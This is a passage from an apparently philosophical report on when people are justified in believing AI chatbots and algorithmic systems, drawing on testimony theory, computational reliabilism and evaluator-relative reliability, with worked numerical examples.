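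*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, denying that a language model is the kind of thing that could deserve trust or fail to deserve it, on the grounds that these models lack internal machinery for verifying claims and maintaining beliefs. Because this argument depends on how the models work, it is weaker against a system that combines a language model with a separate program for checking its answers.

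### Believing something other than the answer

Iizuka considers the question from the user's side. Theories of instruments deal with dials rather than sentences. Theories of testimony assume that the listener believes exactly what the source states, but people often use a source to reach a different belief. A man who keeps his clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and concludes that it is 1:45. Iizuka also imagines a person who sees all colours inverted and reports that a clear sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him for some time can conclude from this that the sky is blue. He is wrong about the sky but still an excellent source for her because his errors are regular, a property Iizuka calls stability.

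Like an instrument with a known error, a chatbot can be useful to people who can correct its mistakes. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often chose the wrong Japanese word for "reliabilism", and that a user who knows its usual mistakes can correct the word. People seldom treat each other this way, partly because it would be disrespectful. With a chatbot, they can ask a question in many versions, and millions of users can share what they learn about its quirks.

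Iizuka proposes to classify the user's belief rather than the machine. If a user takes an output at face value, they regard the system as a testifier; otherwise, they regard it as an instrument. In the instrument case, the system must be stable, and the user must properly believe that it is stable and have a reliable way of forming a belief from the output.

In the testifier case, what counts is the system's reliability together with the user's ability to filter its answers. Let *a* be the share of the system's answers that are true. Let *b* be the chance that the user judges an answer correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then:

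share of the user's beliefs that are true = *ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

In Iizuka's example, the system is right 60% of the time and the user judges 90% of its answers correctly. Out of every 100 answers, she accepts 54 true ones and 4 false ones, so about 93% of her beliefs are true. If she judged only half of the answers correctly, the figure would be 60%, the same as if she accepted every answer. Iizuka leaves open how well real users tell true answers from false ones, because AI systems may not signal their errors as people do.

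The woman took the chatbot's answer at face value, so on this scheme she regarded it as a testifier. That classification determines which conditions her belief has to meet, but it doesn't settle whether she was right to take the answer at face value, which was the issue in the dispute over the default right.

### A reliable statement without a believer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central question about testimony is whether it can generate knowledge or merely transmit it. If it merely transmits knowledge, a listener can learn something only from a speaker who knows it, and a machine without beliefs has no knowledge to pass on.

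Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) contains a well-known case against this view. Stella, a schoolteacher, rejects evolution on religious grounds but accepts that she has to teach it. She prepares her lesson from good scientific sources and correctly tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils seem to learn this from her, although she does not believe it. Lackey concludes that the reliability of the speaker's statement matters, not the speaker's belief. The listener must also have no undefeated reason for doubt and, on Lackey's full view, some positive reason to accept the statement.

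Stella and the shop assistant who warned against ibuprofen both say things they don't believe, but Stella's lesson is based on the science, whereas the shop assistant was after a commission. A mismatch between statement and belief does little harm when something else makes the statement likely to be true. Good training or access to reliable documents might do this for an AI system's statements.

The scientists behind Stella's lesson know that it is true, but a chatbot may put together an answer that nobody ever wrote or believed. Tyler Burge at first required somebody in the chain of sources to know the proposition. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that Burge later required only that the chain as a whole be a good route to truth. Elizabeth Fricker still prefers a speaker who knows to one who is merely reliable, a position that *Reliability and knowledge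 in the epistemology of testimony* disputes.

Lackey does not apply the view to machines. She holds that people acquire testimonial beliefs from persons, who have "all sorts of different intentions, desires, goals, motives". But her definition of testimony also includes communication that others reasonably take to convey information, and Freiman notes that a generous reading would include chatbots. Even if the definition excludes them, her remark about motives is no reason to think that a machine's statements cannot be reliable.

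### Burge's default entitlement

Burge argues for the default right to believe. His Acceptance Principle, as stated in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016), entitles people to accept whatever they understand someone to present as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. An entitlement is a right to believe that people can have without being able to explain or defend it. Burge's argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* presents it, is that speech and writing indicate thought, thought indicates a rational source, and people can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

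The argument that intelligible text has a rational source is harder to defend for a language model, which produces text by calculating probabilities. A defender could say that the rational source is the people who wrote the training text, but perhaps none of them ever presented the particular sentence the model produces as true.

Burge also requires reliability, but only in normal conditions. Graham takes these to be the conditions in which people's ability to understand language formed, both in human evolution and in childhood. A listener keeps the entitlement in abnormal conditions unless they have reason to think the conditions are abnormal. It seems to follow from Burge's theory that a person who mistakes a chatbot's text for a human's keeps the entitlement, while the woman, who knows she is using a machine, may lose it. A child who learns to talk partly with chatbots might have it, since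 chatbots would be part of the child's normal conditions. Graham does not draw these conclusions.

Burge discussed machines directly in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), and Duede and Davey explain his argument in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer took more than a month to check 1,834 cases, too many for anyone to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem depended on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably output truths.

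Burge compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a step relies on that proof and does not have to test her memory first. In the same way, Appel and Haken relied on reasoning that the program had carried out for them. They could accept the printout as long as they had no reason to think the computer was malfunctioning. Relying on a thermometer is different because it involves more than reasoning.

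This entitlement depended on Appel and Haken's understanding of what the program was doing at each stage. Burge contrasted them with people who listen to a mathematical genius whose explanations they cannot follow. These listeners may believe the genius because of a good track record, but that gives them only an inductive reason, not the entitlement that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey argue that trained neural networks are in the same position as the genius. They imagine a network that has never misclassified a test case and now reports that all 1,834 cases work. Since nobody knows what procedure it followed, a mathematician has no such entitlement to accept the result. They propose having the AI system write out a proof and running a transparent proof checker on it. This helps in mathematics, but not with claims that cannot be formally proved, such as the claim that ibuprofen is bad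 for someone's kidneys.

By 2011 Burge had given up the claim that testimony can give people a warrant wholly independent of experience, because a listener has to perceive the words. He kept the Acceptance Principle. The change undermines his claim that Appel and Haken needed no empirical support, but it doesn't undermine the default right to believe.

### Which theories support which account

Wheeler's condition and Lackey's both concern the source, specifically how often the machine, or statements of the relevant kind, are right. They come closest to detectability in principle, which adds that some possible means could show how often they are right. Lackey also requires the listener to have positive reasons, which goes beyond detectability in principle.

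Iizuka's formula supports evaluator-relative reliability, because the result changes with the user's skill even if the system stays the same. Magnus's observations also support it, since an auditor can calibrate a chatbot but a patient cannot. Burge's account is harder to classify, because normal conditions for understanding language are much the same for everybody, but a program can be transparent to the people who wrote it and opaque to everyone else, so the entitlement he described in 1998 varies from person to person.

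Sparrow and Flenady argue that reliability alone is never enough, because a person must also take responsibility. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* denies that language models can be objects of trust at all. Almotahari denies only that they can make assertions, and so can agree that a reliable model gives its users knowledge. Freiman and Petruzella could accept either account, since neither of them sets a level of accuracy that a source must reach.

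### Whether a reliabilist can stay neutral

Simple process reliabilism does not need to distinguish speakers from instruments, because it applies the same test to beliefs from a thermometer and beliefs from a neighbour. Elizabeth Fricker notes in *Unreliable Testimony* that Goldman extended his theory to testimony. Graham explains that, on this theory, the Acceptance Principle is at most an empirical truth, which holds if accepting what one is told turns out to be reliable. Whether the principle covers chatbots then depends on how often accepting their answers leads to true beliefs, not on whether chatbots can make assertions.

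Whether an AI system is classed as a speaker or an instrument can matter again when a reliabilist describes the process that produced a belief. Suppose that a man accepts 900 statements from people, of which 90% are true, and 100 from a chatbot, of which 60% are true. If the process is "believing what I am told", 870 of his 1,000 beliefs are true, or 87%. If it is "believing this chatbot", the figure is 60%. If justification requires 80% reliability, his beliefs from the chatbot are justified on the broad description but not on the narrow one. To choose between the descriptions, a reliabilist may need to know whether the man handles the chatbot's answers as he handles people's, which does not depend on whether the chatbot is really a speaker.

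It is also unclear what to count when assessing a chatbot's reliability. If Sparrow and Flenady are right that AI outputs have no meaning of their own, a chatbot gives no true answers, only strings of words that readers interpret. Evaluator-relative reliability avoids this problem because it counts the reader's beliefs. On the account of detectability in principle, testers would first have to agree on how to read the outputs, for instance by giving the words their ordinary English meaning. Thermometer makers do something similar when they take a mark on a glass tube to mean 26 degrees.

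A reliabilist has to take a position on whether vouching affects justification. Suppose two copies of a chatbot are each right about drug interactions 97% of the time, but a hospital vouches for only one. A woman reads the same answer from each and forms her belief in the same way. For a process reliabilist, she is equally justified in both cases, but Sparrow and Flenady would say that only the hospital's copy gives her a justification. The reliabilist can still welcome the hospital's involvement, because a hospital that is accountable for errors has a reason to look for them.

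## Reliability that depends on who uses the system

Neither the woman who asked about ibuprofen nor a pharmacist can follow the billions of calculations behind a chatbot's answer. Philosophers of science met this difficulty earlier with computer simulations, which researchers use to work out how an epidemic or the climate, for example, will develop. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called it "epistemic opacity". A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result.

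Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time. An accountant who has just written a long spreadsheet formula knows every step, but a colleague who only reads the total does not. In five years the accountant may have forgotten the steps, which would make the formula opaque to her too. People can also differ over which steps are relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to matter.

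Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is essentially opaque to a person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could reproduce computations so fast and complex. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* quotes a 2004 passage in which Humphreys imagines slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step. The computation would then be transparent in principle, but scientists need the speed, so Humphreys concluded that they have to stop insisting on transparency.

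*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) describes two ways it can be impossible for a person to know the steps of a computation. She may be unable to access them, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or she may have them all and still be unable to check them. "Impossible" here means impossible for someone with human limits of time, space and mental capacity. A short program that only prints a greeting is not opaque to someone who knows the computer's circuits, because she can justify each step. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits AI systems well. A chatbot is less opaque to a developer who knows what data it learned from than to a patient, though the developer can't say what each number in the model does either.

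Process reliabilism has never required people to know how a process works before it can justify their beliefs. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat is justified in believing that it is one, even if they know nothing about how eyes work. Tossing a coin to decide what to believe is perfectly transparent, but it is right only by chance. So opacity does not by itself make a belief unjustified, though it removes one way of finding out whether the process that produced the belief is reliable.

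### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek call their theory computational reliabilism. They adapt Goldman's principle to computer simulations, holding that a person's belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. Goldman had hesitantly restricted the belief-forming process to the believer's nervous system, whereas Durán and Formanek identify it with the simulation. Durán has since extended the theory to other algorithms, including machine learning.

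The theory also requires more than Goldman's. For Goldman, a belief can be justified even if nobody has shown that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this view cannot account for scientific practice, since researchers put great effort into testing their simulations and judging how much each test is worth. The two still accept Goldman's view for the belief itself, so a researcher can learn from a simulation simply because it is reliable. But she has to give reasons if she claims that the simulation, or a method of testing it, is reliable.

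Those reasons may themselves rest on something unreliable. Durán and Formanek mention a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which needs random starting positions. If the program that generates the positions does not produce random ones, researchers cannot trust the results, so they need a chain of reliable processes. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. Goldman's theory avoids this regress by not requiring reasons. Computational reliabilism brings it back, but only for people who claim that a process is reliable. The woman with back pain would not need reasons unless, for example, her sister asked why anyone should believe the chatbot.

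Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result.
3. The history of successes and failures with the methods used.
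4. Expert knowledge, which shapes the model's assumptions and the range of results that researchers will accept.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the share of people affected was 5 to 10% larger in the regional model. Such agreement is good evidence only if the models do not share a mistake. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger, but offer no way to measure the difference.

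The theory gets around opacity because none of the four sources requires anyone to follow the computation step by step. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, separates three things people have wanted from the theory: an answer to opacity, a justification for believing that computational processes and their results are reliable, and reassurance that trust in them is possible. The answer to opacity does not provide the other two. Even if people can do without transparency, somebody still has to show that a particular system is reliable.

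### Reliability indicators

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, replaces the four sources with a more open list of "reliability indicators". Craig's indicator properties are features that an inquirer detects in an informant. Durán's indicators are methods, measurements, practices and skills that help to make an algorithm reliable, and he sorts them into three types:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, the treatment of errors and the care taken with data.
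- Computer-based scientific practice concerns how well the algorithm incorporates established concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
- The social construction of reliability includes replication, debate among researchers and acceptance by the communities concerned.

Durán illustrates the list with BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical data for useful drugs. It picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The system organised its data by known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, which counts as scientific practice. Other researchers then warned that baricitinib could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team behind the finding largely agreed. Durán counts this debate among the social indicators. He regards all indicators as provisional, and their weight depends on context.

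His other main example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to classify the people in more than 1,850 identity photos as criminals or non-criminals. It was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had found a real pattern in the original photos. Durán still judges it unreliable, because it relied on facial features alone and had no connection with any theory of crime.

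This verdict is surprising on Goldman's ratio. One could defend it by arguing that the network's 95% accuracy would not extend to other photos. Durán wonders whether the network would do as well on larger and more varied sets, and he now defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. (His earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, gave a frequentist theory, concerned with how often outputs are in fact good.) This defence stays within reliabilism. But Durán also holds that Wu and Zhang would lack justification however accurate their network was, which adds a requirement of scientific merit that Goldman's theory does not contain. A process reliabilist would do better to treat the indicators as evidence that a system gives mostly true outputs, not as a substitute for accuracy.

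Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one setting and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. But so far nothing in the theory implies that reliability also varies between users in the same setting.

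### From outputs to beliefs

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, take that further step. They accept much of computational reliabilism but think that it attributes reliability to the wrong thing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Computational reliabilism is about when people are justified in their beliefs.
2. A person's belief does not come from the computation alone, because she also has to read the output, interpret it and decide whether to accept it.
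3. The reliability that matters for her justification is therefore that of the whole process, including what she does with the output.
4. People handle the same output differently, because they differ in ability, training and background knowledge.
5. The same system can therefore belong to a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another.

Suppose a robot's camera software labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious, because the percentage is a score the software calculates, not a record of how often such labels have been right.

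Schmidt and Blatt call a machine's ability to produce correct results "computer reliability". They call the reliability of the whole process that leads to a person's belief "human-computer reliability", which depends heavily on computer reliability. When a machine is fully automated, so that nobody forms a belief before it acts, it may make sense to assess computer reliability alone. This report calls human-computer reliability "evaluator-relative reliability", and Schmidt and Blatt give the most direct argument for it.

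Their main case shows why counting true outputs is not enough. KIARA, a German research project, is developing rescue robots that police officers could send into a building where someone may have made a radioactive bomb. The robot maps the radiation it finds, but the map is currently designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may not show other kinds of contamination. One officer sees a clear area on the map and believes the room is safe. A trained colleague believes only that the robot has found no radiation from solid objects there. The first officer may be wrong even if the map is entirely correct about what it is designed to show. Checking the map's outputs would not reveal his mistake, because he made it in interpreting them.

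The fourth step is an empirical claim, which Schmidt and Blatt support with research showing that people often have an incomplete or wrong picture of AI systems. How well users judge particular answers is a separate question. If everyone handled outputs the same way, human-computer reliability would still be distinct from computer reliability, but it would not vary between users.

### One classifier and two users

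Suppose an image classifier labels 200 images. Half of them resemble its training images, and it labels 95 of these 100 correctly. The other half don't, and it labels only 50 of those correctly. A novice believes every label, so 72.5% of the beliefs he forms are true. An expert can tell which images resemble the training images and believes only those labels, so 95% of the beliefs she forms are true.

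| User | Labels believed | True beliefs | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 200 | 145 | 72.5% |
| Expert | 100 | 95 | 95% |

The computer reliability is 72.5% in both cases. If the bar is 90%, the classifier is a reliable source for the expert but not for the novice. The expert does not have to spot individual mistakes. Like the novice, she believes the five wrong labels on familiar images. General caution would not be enough to help her. A user who ignored half of the labels at random would still be right about 72.5% of the time, and one who mistakenly trusted only the labels on unfamiliar images would be right 50% of the time.

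The expert's policy leaves her with no belief about half of the images, so she misses 50 correct labels. Goldman's ratio does not reflect this loss because it includes only the beliefs a person forms, but the loss would matter to an officer who has to search every room.

The novice's result also depends on which images she sees. If 90% of them were familiar, her share of true beliefs would be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, just above the bar. The expert's share stays at 95% whatever the mix. A novice can therefore be reliable in a factory where every part looks like the training images and unreliable at a disaster site, without changing how she treats the labels. Tests of a system in familiar surroundings may not show how much its reliability depends on the user.

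### How the stakes affect the threshold

Whether 72.5% or 95% is enough depends on the threshold. Schmidt and Blatt argue that computational reliabilism has no adequate account of where the threshold lies, and that it should rise with the moral stakes. They draw on a well-known pair of examples. You drive past your bank on a Friday, see long queues and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that the bank is open then. In one version, failing to pay in your cheque this week would cost you a small fine, while in the other it would be disastrous. Many people are inclined to say that you know the bank will be open in the first version but not in the second, although your memory is equally good in both.

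Pragmatic encroachment is the idea that practical matters can affect whether someone knows something. If it is correct, a process can be reliable enough for one purpose and not for another. At a 70% threshold for sorting holiday photos, the classifier is reliable for both the novice and the expert. At 90% it is reliable only for the expert, and at a 99% threshold for finding explosives it is reliable for neither. Schmidt and Blatt add that when the stakes are higher, anyone who claims that the process is reliable also needs to give more thorough reasons.

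A single threshold may not be enough, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose two radiation maps each label 95 of 100 rooms correctly, but one marks five safe rooms as dangerous and the other marks five dangerous rooms as safe. The second is much more dangerous for an officer who relies on it. Schmidt and Blatt therefore suggest setting separate limits for false alarms and missed dangers, and comparing error rates across social groups.

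Opponents of pragmatic encroachment hold that the stakes affect what people should do but not what they know. On their view, you know that the bank is open on Saturday in both versions, or in neither, but in the second you should check anyway because the consequences of a mistake would be so serious. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge this debate and make their claim conditional on some form of encroachment, but little of their practical advice depends on encroachment being true. Someone who rejects it can agree that the police should demand a more accurate map than a photographer needs, and disagree only about whether the police and the photographer also have different standards for "justified".

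The threshold also depends on whose stakes count. Suppose an officer and a family next door read the same map in the same way, but a mistake would harm only the family. If each person's own interests set the threshold, the officer might be justified in believing that the building is safe while the family was not. Schmidt and Blatt avoid this by basing the threshold on how the system is used, so everyone who relies on the map in the same operation has the same threshold. This works for a rescue robot, which has a definite job, but less well for a chatbot. The question about ibuprofen might come from a student writing an essay or from a patient with damaged kidneys, and whoever sets the threshold may not know which.

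### Whether the two users follow different processes

A critic can accept the figures in the classifier example and still deny that reliability is relative to anyone. On this view, the novice and the expert follow different processes. The novice believes every label, which is right 72.5% of the time on these images, while the expert believes only labels on familiar images, which is right 95% of the time. Each rate is the same for anyone who follows that process. Nobody concludes from Goldman's goat example that the reliability of sight is relative to persons, even though people who take a good look do better than people who glance from a distance.

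This objection seems correct. If the novice learned to recognise familiar images and ignored the rest, she would be as reliable as the expert. "Reliable for the expert" is then shorthand for "reliable when someone handles the outputs as the expert does". But even then, the classifier by itself has no reliability rate that settles whether its users are justified, which is the point Schmidt and Blatt most need. The person also still matters, because some people may be unable to follow the better process. An expert may need years to learn to spot unfamiliar images, and she may not be able to state how she does it as a rule.

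The objection also depends on describing the processes narrowly. If the process is described broadly as "believing this classifier", both users follow the same one, and 240 of their 300 beliefs, or 80%, are correct. A plausible reason to prefer the narrower descriptions is that the expert's habit of ignoring unfamiliar images helps produce her beliefs.

Durán could also point to his remark, which Schmidt and Blatt quote, that a process is "broader than the algorithm" and includes the social, technical and scientific setting in which people design, use and maintain it. They think he has acknowledged their point without working out its consequences. If "use" covers how an individual reader interprets an output, Durán has to accept that reliability can differ between the novice and the expert. If it covers only things like maintenance and professional standards, reliability is still the same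 for two people in the same hospital, however differently they read the screen.

Durán's 2026 definition points toward the narrower reading, since it calls an algorithmic system reliable when its outputs are true most of the time. If that requires 90% of outputs to be true, the expert is not justified in believing any of the labels, although she is right about 95% of those she believes. Durán does bring in the user in one case, where he imagines a version of BenevolentAI that only analyses data, without any medical theory. He grants that researchers could be justified in accepting its suggestion once they had checked it against background knowledge and clinical trials. He says the reliability then shifts to the person who reinterprets the output.

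Durán could also use his idea of local reliability and call the classifier reliable for familiar images only. This gives the right result for the expert. But suppose she and the novice look at the same familiar image and both correctly believe it shows a door. On Durán's account both beliefs would be justified, because a locally reliable system produced both labels. On Schmidt and Blatt's account only the expert's is, because the novice would have believed a label on an unfamiliar image just as readily. Their verdict seems closer to Goldman's theory, on which whether a belief is justified depends on the type of process the believer used. The novice used the same process for every image. The woman with back pain may be in the novice's position. A chatbot may well be reliable about common drugs like lisinopril and ibuprofen, but she might have believed an equally fluent answer about a rare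 one.

Even if each process has the same reliability rate for everyone, people differ in the reasons they can give for thinking it reliable. An officer who has trained with the robot knows some of the map's limits from experience. The head of operations may know only that the officer passed the training, and the public may have only a certificate as evidence. Schmidt and Blatt, drawing on Alvarado, add that whoever assesses a system needs some information about its inner workings to know what kinds of error to expect. The expert in the classifier example also needed such information, since she could not have picked out the familiar images without some idea of the classifier's training data.

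## Whether the listener has to check

A listener can believe all testimony, as the novice in the classifier example believed every label, or disregard what there is reason to distrust, as the expert did. Some philosophers hold that a listener gains knowledge from testimony only by monitoring, which means being sensitive to signs that a source is mistaken or insincere. If they are right, someone who believes every answer a chatbot gives gains no knowledge from it, however accurate it is. Others reply that reliabilists have no grounds for requiring monitoring, because believing everything one hears is already reliable when most of it is true.

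### The demand for monitoring

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, rejects the default right to believe speakers, calling it an "epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Anyone who has fully mastered a language knows that lies and honest mistakes are common, at least on some subjects. A listener should therefore not conclude that a statement is true merely because somebody made it, just as nobody should assume that a wild mushroom is safe if many are poisonous.

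Fricker herself requires only that the listener would notice signs of untrustworthiness if there were any, and would respond to them. The listener doesn't have to investigate the speaker. Listeners usually pick up on such signs without being aware of it, and afterwards may be able to say only that they didn't like the look of someone. Sincerity remains the default, so a listener who is alert and notices nothing wrong may take the speaker to be sincere.

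*Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert, 2025) retells an example that Sanford Goldberg used in 2007 to defend a similar condition. Polyanna thinks the best of everyone and never considers that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. She believes what an honest speaker tells her and has no reason to doubt it, but she would have believed it even if she had one. Goldberg concludes that her belief is unjustified, because a listener must be disposed to respond to reasons for doubt even when there are none. An unconscious process could do this by comparing each new statement with what the listener already believes. Burge's default entitlement requires neither Fricker's watchfulness nor Goldberg's comparison.

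The woman who asked about ibuprofen was probably more careful than Polyanna. She would have hesitated if the chatbot had recommended 40 tablets a day, because that conflicts with what most people know about painkillers. But if it had told her that the two drugs were safe together, she would have had no belief to check the answer against, and a chatbot has no face or voice to judge it by.

### Herbert's redundancy argument

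Herbert asks why a reliabilist would require monitoring at all. On Goldman's theory, a process only has to produce mostly true beliefs, so monitoring is necessary only if people would believe too many falsehoods without it. Herbert thinks they would not, because social norms keep most speakers honest. Liars tend to feel guilty, the people they deceive resent it, and third parties disapprove. A known liar may lose standing or other people's help. Many people have also internalised the norm, so they tell the truth even when nobody could catch them lying.

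Suppose you pick marbles blindfolded from a jar of 90 red ones and 10 blue ones. You will pick mostly red marbles even if you don't inspect each one. In the same way, Herbert argues, a listener who accepts everything she is told in an honest community ends up with mostly true beliefs. Monitoring may be reliable too, but it is redundant. Even Polyanna can gain knowledge if she lives among honest people, and anyone who finds this unacceptable must object to something other than her reliability, such as her rationality.

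The argument from honesty to truth is too quick, because honest speakers also make mistakes. If 95% of statements are honest and 90% of the honest ones are correct, only 85.5% of statements are both honest and true. A reliabilist should therefore ask what share of statements is true, regardless of why they are true.

Herbert also draws on lie-detection experiments. In a typical one, observers watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge whether each is telling the truth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Bond and DePaulo's review of 384 research samples found accuracy rates within a few points of that, even for professionals and long-term acquaintances. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) assumes a generous average of 57%, a figure Herbert repeats.

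Observers have a strong tendency to assume honesty, which the average does not show. They judged 77.9% of the honest statements to be honest, but also 65.1% of the lies. Their accuracy therefore depends on the share of statements that are honest. When Levine and colleagues showed people sequences in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the statements were honest, accuracy rose with that share. Michaelian and Herbert conclude that if honesty is common enough to make monitoring reliable, it is also common enough to make blind trust reliable.

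The results are poor partly because people look for the wrong signs. Many expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact, and *Deception detection research* lists philosophers who share this expectation. But according to research that Michaelian cites, neither habit seems to be related to lying. Liars do tend to speak in a higher voice and give fewer details, but the differences are small and vary from one speaker to the next.

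In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker replies that we can learn little about everyday life from such experiments. People led through a building full of holograms and trick mirrors would form many false beliefs, but researchers could not conclude from this that eyesight is unreliable elsewhere. She also imagines Ella, a teenager who can always tell when her friends are lying, because they rarely lie and do it badly. Ella then moves to a city school full of practised liars, where she is as perceptive as before but can no longer tell who is lying.

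Fricker is right that reliability depends on the surroundings, but her suggestion that listeners use background knowledge to screen out lies is harder to support. Michaelian cites a study in which people described lies they had discovered, and they had used prior knowledge to discover only 2.1% of them. People often find out about lies later, from other evidence, which can correct a belief but doesn't make them better at deciding what to believe when they first hear a claim.

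### What checking adds

A formula shows when checking matters. (Its letters do not have the same meanings as in Iizuka's formula.) Let *b* be the share of statements that are true, *a* the share of true statements that the listener accepts, and *f* the share of false statements that she accepts. Then:

share of accepted statements that are true = *ba* ÷ (*ba* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a listener accepts 80% of true statements and 40% of false ones. If 90 of every 100 statements she hears are true, she accepts 72 true ones and 4 false ones, so 94.7% of her new beliefs are true. If only 50 are true, she accepts 40 true ones and 20 false ones, and the figure falls to 66.7%. Someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

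If reliability requires 90%, checking makes this listener reliable only when *b* is between about 0.82 and 0.9. Above that range she would be reliable even if she believed everything, and below it she falls short of 90% even with checking. The range is wider for better judges. The table compares her with someone who believes everything, the observers in the lie-detection experiments (counting honest statements as true and lies as false) and the user in Iizuka's example, who judged 90% of answers correctly.

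| Listener | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Beliefs true if half of statements are true | Beliefs true if 90% are true | Share of true statements needed for 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Lie-detection observers | 77.9% | 65.1% | 54.5% | 91.5% | 88.3% |
| Listener in the example | 80% | 40% | 66.7% | 94.7% | 81.8% |
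| Iizuka's user | 90% | 10% | 90% | 98.8% | 50% |

How much checking helps depends on the ratio of *a* to *f*. When the two are equal, checking doesn't help, as with the user who ignored half of the classifier's labels at random. They are close to equal for the lie-detection observers. Iizuka's user, by contrast, checks well enough that even a source that is right half the time would be reliable for her.

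Herbert is therefore right that a reliabilist cannot require monitoring in every case, since it is unnecessary whenever *b* is above the threshold. But the claim that blind trust is reliable wherever monitoring is reliable holds only for poor judges. The pharmacist's chatbot was right 70% of the time, and she was a reliable believer only because she checked its answers and recognised most of its errors.

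The formula also shows where the two accounts of a reliable source differ. The account of detectability in principle concerns the share of true answers, *b*, which depends on the system and the questions. Evaluator-relative reliability combines *b* with the acceptance rates, *a* and *f*, which also depend on the evaluator.

### Stricter standards

Herbert rejects one possible defence of monitoring, that a belief is justified only if it comes from the most reliable process available. On this proposal, listeners would have to monitor whenever it improved their accuracy, even from 95% to 96%. But if shops sold spectacles that made anyone's eyesight more accurate than normal, people who didn't wear them could still know what they saw, just as people with a calculator in their pocket can know the result of a sum they did in their heads. The proposal would also have the odd result that, if a chatbot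 was right about drug interactions 97% of the time and a doctor 95%, nobody with the chatbot at hand could gain a justified belief from the doctor alone.

Goldman's condition about available processes is weaker, because it counts only processes that would have led the person to drop the belief. Suppose the woman had a leaflet about her blood-pressure drug in a drawer, and reading it counts as an available process. Since the leaflet would have confirmed the chatbot's correct answer, leaving it unread does not make her belief unjustified. If the chatbot had wrongly told her that the combination was safe, her belief would have been unjustified, because reading the leaflet would have led her to drop it.

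In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker considers a different standard, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if the listener could not easily have formed a similar false belief in the same way. The listener then needs a filter that would catch every false statement she might easily have come across. If a friend tells you the truth 98% of the time but might easily have lied without your detecting it, you don't gain knowledge even from her true statements. Herbert's marble example does not answer this problem, because the standard does not depend on proportions. The standard is very demanding, so a chatbot that is right 99% of the time would give its users no knowledge if they might easily have received one of its errors and believed it. But Fricker doubts that knowledge from testimony always requires so much.

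### Whether the premise about honesty covers AI systems

Herbert's argument is about people, and few of the pressures that keep people honest act on a chatbot. Nobody can ostracise it, and it probably doesn't feel guilt. Users may resent a false answer, but the penalty falls on the company, which may lose customers. Training can partly replace social sanctions, since people or programs give bad answers lower scores, but they can penalise only the errors they notice. Internalised norms help keep people honest even when nobody would notice an error. Training may give a model something comparable, but observations about human communities are not evidence that it does.

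Herbert also cites Mona Simion's argument that speakers have an interest in asserting only what they know, because doing so gives them a good reputation. AI companies have a similar interest, but errors hurt their reputation only if people discover them. Many people in the KFF poll did not report seeing a doctor or other provider after asking an AI tool about their health, so they may never learn whether the answer was right.

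A chatbot can also give false answers without dishonesty. Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence, and notes that an honest mistake is harder to notice than a lie. To judge competence, the listener usually has to know something about the speaker's strengths and weaknesses, and most users know little about a chatbot's. A user who switches from asking about common drugs to asking about rare ones may be in Ella's position after her move, but with no sign on the screen that her situation has changed.

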